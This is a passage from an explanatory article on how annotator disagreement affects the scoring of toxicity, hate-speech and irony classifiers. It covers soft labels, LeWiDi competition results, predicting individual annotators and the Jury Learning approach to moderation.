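| Task | Scored on majority labels | Scored on everyone's raw answers | Scored on estimated primary labels |
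|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of news articles | 100% | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 100% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Which meaning of a word a sentence uses | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Scoring a model against individual annotators instead of the majority makes a large difference for toxicity but almost none for word meanings.

They also tested a real toxicity model, based on a popular design from a public competition. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 on majority labels to 0.726 on primary labels. (The abstract gives the drop as 0.95 to 0.73, but that compares the best published model with the imaginary one.) Precision barely changed, from 0.527 to 0.514. Recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499, because many "toxic" answers come from people who were outvoted, and a model that follows the majority misses them.

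### The ceiling on agreement with individuals

Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on every comment. A model that always returns the majority answer scores 100% on the gold labels but agrees with only 60% of individual answers. No model that gives one answer per comment can agree with more. If annotators are unanimous on 70% of comments and split 60 to 40 on the rest, the maximum agreement is 88%.

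Disagreement also shrinks the differences between models when they are scored against individual annotators. If every comment splits annotators 60 to 40, a model that gets 90% of the gold labels right agrees with 58% of individual answers (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%). A ten-point gain on the benchmark therefore adds only two points of agreement with individual annotators, which users might barely notice.

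Gordon and colleagues describe the majority model's scores as the highest that any classifier could reach. That is true for accuracy but not for ROC AUC. Suppose three comments strike 0%, 40% and 100% of people as toxic. The majority model gives the first two the same score, and its ROC AUC against individual answers is 0.86. A model that returns the percentages ranks the second comment above the first and gets 0.95. So an ROC AUC of 0.73 isn't a limit for toxicity models that give graded scores. The majority model's recall isn't a limit either, since a model can reach 100% recall by flagging every comment.

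The corrected numbers also depend on how well the method detects inconsistency. Gordon and colleagues checked this on 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same Jigsaw comment at least three times, and treated that person's most frequent answer as the true primary label. The correction closed only about 27% of the accuracy gap between single answers and these labels, and 36% of the ROC AUC gap, so the corrected toxicity score is probably still a little low.

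For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimate inconsistency with a technique from film recommendation systems. They predict each person's answers from those of people who answered similarly, and count wrong predictions as inconsistency. They acknowledge that someone with an unusual but stable opinion will look inconsistent. On the Jigsaw data, this technique raised the majority model's ROC AUC from 0.73 to 0.81. The credibility figure of 62.6% relies entirely on it, so the true ceiling for that task could well be lower.

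### Scoring the spread of answers

The other approach scores a model on whether it predicts how annotators split. Learning With Disagreements, a series of research competitions, tests this with soft labels. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the second competition, in which 30 teams submitted predictions for four datasets.

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators per text | Texts with full agreement |
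|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit (hate speech in tweets about immigration and Brexit) | 1,120 | 6 | 69% |
| ArMIS (sexism in Arabic tweets) | 943 | 3 | 65% |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations with chatbots) | 4,050 | 2 to 8 | 86% |
| MD-Agreement (offensive tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and COVID-19) | 10,753 | 5 | 42% |

The simplest way to compare two sets of shares is the Manhattan distance:

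distance = sum over the answers of |model's share − annotators' share|

If a model predicts 90% "toxic" and the annotators split 60 to 40, the distance is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. The 2023 competition used cross-entropy instead, which is minus the sum of (annotators' share × natural logarithm of the model's share). For a comment that 60% of annotators call toxic, the two measures give:

| Model's prediction for "toxic" | Matches the majority label | Manhattan distance | Cross-entropy |
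|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| 40% | No | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 90% | Yes | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 100% | Yes | 0.8 | Infinite |

Lower is better for both. The model that predicts 40% gets the gold label wrong, but it describes the annotators better than the one that predicts 90%.

With cross-entropy, a perfect prediction scores 0.67 here but would score 0 on a comment whose annotators all agreed, so scores from different datasets aren't comparable. The organisers switched to distance measures for the 2025 competition.

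In the competition, F1 and the soft measure ranked systems differently. On ArMIS, the two entries with the best F1 on majority labels (0.85) tied for fourteenth on cross-entropy, with 0.67. A model that answered 50% for every tweet would get 0.69, so these two had learned almost nothing about how annotators split. The winners on cross-entropy scored 0.47, with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.83. A perfect prediction would get about 0.22 if the test tweets were as contested as the whole dataset, so even the winners had room to improve.

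Ohman and Koufakou propose soft labels for emotions as well, with measures for texts that have several emotions and for how strong each one is.

#### Where the majority label means least

Three of the six HS-Brexit annotators were Muslim immigrants in the UK, and the other three were a control group. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed about a tweet, the Muslim annotators had called it hateful and the control group hadn't. The organisers settled these three-to-three ties at random, so the gold label gives one group's judgement, chosen by chance, and hides the disagreement. A soft label of 50% is more accurate, but it also doesn't show which group called the tweet hateful.

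Leonardelli and colleagues also found that, on the most contested texts in all four datasets, the fourteen best systems got the majority label wrong 46% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Much of that error may come from the labels. Suppose 60% of people find a tweet offensive, and five annotators split three to two. In 40% of such splits, the three will say the tweet isn't offensive, so a model that always predicted the public's majority view would still get 40% of these labels wrong.

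#### Agreed and disputed questions about TikTok posts

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) uses different measures for questions on which people agree and questions on which they don't. Annotators answered five questions about each of 300 posts related to a state election in Saxony that TikTok had removed. They mostly agreed on whether a post was political (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). They agreed less on whether it was intolerant (0.48), meant to amuse (0.55) or meant to provoke thought (0.38).

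Six multimodal models, which process images as well as text, answered the same questions. Ruiz and colleagues scored the models against the majority labels on the agreed questions, using F1. On the disputed ones, they used measures such as the Brier score, here the squared difference between the model's share of "yes" answers over five runs and the annotators' share. They conclude that the larger models did best on agreed questions, while medium-sized models often matched the spread of human answers better on disputed ones.

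The results support this for one question and one family of models. On intolerance, the medium-sized Qwen 2.5 VL had a Brier score of 0.12 and the largest had 0.20 (lower is better), even though the largest did far better on the agreed questions. But the largest also did slightly better on the other two disputed questions. In the Gemma 3 family, the medium-sized model matched or beat the largest on the agreed questions too, so it may simply have been the better model for these posts.

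More worryingly, when judging whether a post was meant to amuse, all six models did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.26 and 0.38. Answering 50% for every post can never score above 0.25, because the predicted share is never off by more than 50 percentage points.

The study also sorts questions rather than individual posts. A post that every annotator called intolerant still counts as disputed, so the results don't show how the models handled the posts that annotators disagreed on.

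### Predicting each annotator's answer

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third competition, which added the task of predicting each annotator's answers. The competition's four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. None is labeled for hate speech, stance or emotion, though irony complicates all three.

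The organisers used the Manhattan distance for irony and the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart two answers are, for rating scales. If everyone rates a reply 2 out of 6 for sarcasm, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a model that predicts 3 and 4 for a model that predicts 6, while the Manhattan distance would be the same for both.

506 people judged 18,778 replies in nine languages for irony. The best system correctly predicted 71.1% of their individual answers. Always predicting the most common answer got 68.4%, and only the winning team did significantly better.

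Systems did much better on the two datasets in which the same four people labelled all 500 items. The error rate for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 34.5% for the most common answer to 12.4% for the best system. The leading systems for these datasets also used the explanations that annotators wrote for their answers, which an ordinary benchmark doesn't have.

The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier answers improved predictions a lot and that demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did get better predictions by including nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these systems would predict a new annotator's answers.

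#### People who are hard to predict

An average score can hide large differences between annotators. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 English datasets, including HS-Brexit, MD-Agreement and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. For each annotator, the study measured how often other people gave a different answer and how much of the dataset the annotator had labelled.

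The methods did worse on people who disagreed more with others. Each standard deviation of disagreement raised the squared error by 0.025, where 1 is the largest possible error. On a yes-or-no question with yes-or-no predictions, that would mean about 2.5 more wrong predictions per hundred. The number of examples a person had labelled made no significant difference, which is surprising because more examples should make that person's labels easier to predict.

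Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that the methods are biased towards people with popular opinions. That is probably true to some extent, but some of the people who disagreed with others may have been careless. Some link between agreement and predictability is also unavoidable, because a method that predicts the average answer to each text, as some of the 15 did, will always do best for people near the average. Still, the result held whichever family of methods the researchers left out.

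### How many annotators a text needs

A soft label from five people is a rough estimate. If 40% of the public would call the kettle post hateful, the share among five annotators will be exactly 40% only about a third of the time, and it will be 0%, 80% or 100% about one time in six. With three annotators, the share can't be 40%.

This limits the score even a perfect model can get. If it predicts 40% for such posts and the benchmark compares that with the answers of five people, the Manhattan distance will average 0.33. For posts that split the public 80 to 20, it will average 0.26. The best distance for irony in the 2025 competition was 0.42, with about five annotators per reply, so a good part of that distance may come from the small panels rather than the model.

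The right number of annotators depends on what the benchmark is for. Suppose its builder can pay for 5,000 labels, and a model's answers match those of 90% of people on half the texts and 60% on the other half.

| Design | Margin of error for the model's average agreement with people | Margin of error for the share on one text that splits people 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 texts, 1 annotator each | ±1.2 points | No useful estimate |
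| 1,000 texts, 5 annotators each | ±1.5 points | ±43 points |
| 100 texts, 50 annotators each | ±3.1 points | ±14 points |

One randomly chosen annotator per text is enough to measure how often a model agrees with people, as long as there are plenty of texts. It isn't enough to show which texts people disagree about, or to separate differences of opinion from inconsistency unless some people label a text twice. A builder who wants to use the share of annotators who chose a label for a particular text, for example to decide which comments a moderator should see, needs dozens of annotators for that text. Five per text, a common choice, is too few for reliable shares, and it makes the average agreement a little less precise than spreading the same number of labels over more texts.

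More annotators don't help if they are the wrong people. On the HS-Brexit tweets that divided the two groups, the soft label is 50% because three of the six annotators chosen were Muslim immigrants. If only one of the six had been a Muslim immigrant, and each group had answered the same way, the label would have been 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of what the British public thinks. ArMIS chose a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman to cover a range of views, so a share of one-third means only that one of those three called the tweet sexist.

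Any fault in the question, such as the forced choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" on the Davidson form, also affects a soft label. Removing inconsistency won't fix this, because an annotator can consistently pick the same label for tweets that are both.

### Choosing whose answers decide

If a model predicts that 40% of people will find a post hateful, a moderator must still decide whether to remove it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose that whoever runs the system explicitly choose whose opinions count, by filling the seats of an imaginary jury.

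The system learns from a dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) and gave details such as race, gender and politics. A moderator assigns the twelve seats on a jury to groups, for example three to Black women and two to conservatives. The system fills each seat with a random annotator from the assigned group, predicts how each of the twelve would rate a new comment, and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this for 100 juries and uses the median result. An average of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

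Suppose 40% of the public but 80% of refugees would call the kettle post hateful, and the jury decides by majority vote. If the public fills all twelve seats, about 16% of juries will call the post hateful. If refugees fill six of them, about 68% will. The moderator has to decide how many seats refugees should get, and anyone who knows the allocation can argue about it. The system can also find the smallest change in the allocation that would reverse a decision, and the moderator can vary the allocation by topic, such as by having more women judge comments about women's rights.

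The predictions of an individual's rating of a new comment were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. A version given people's groups but not their earlier answers had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using individuals' earlier answers. The errors were also more even across groups. For Black annotators the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, and for Asian annotators from 0.83 to 0.62.

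Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar sites to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's own annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments. Pairs of annotators had disagreed 46.4% of the time on these comments, against 37.2% on the others.

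The 14% comes from comparing the moderators' juries with a different and less accurate model, so it includes more than the effect of the moderators' choices. Some decisions would probably have changed even if the juries had the same makeup as the original annotators. Running the jury system with seats in the dataset's own proportions would have isolated the effect of composition.

Someone still has to pick the cut-off for the jury's average score, and a cut-off of 2 would leave up many comments that a cut-off of 1 would remove. Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator could pack a jury with racists, or use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy, and they recommend that platforms publish the jury's composition.

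No juror sees the comment, so the verdict depends on how well the system predicts the jurors' answers. If the results of Lowmanstone and colleagues apply here, the predictions will be least reliable for people with unusual opinions, who may be the people a moderator wanted to include.
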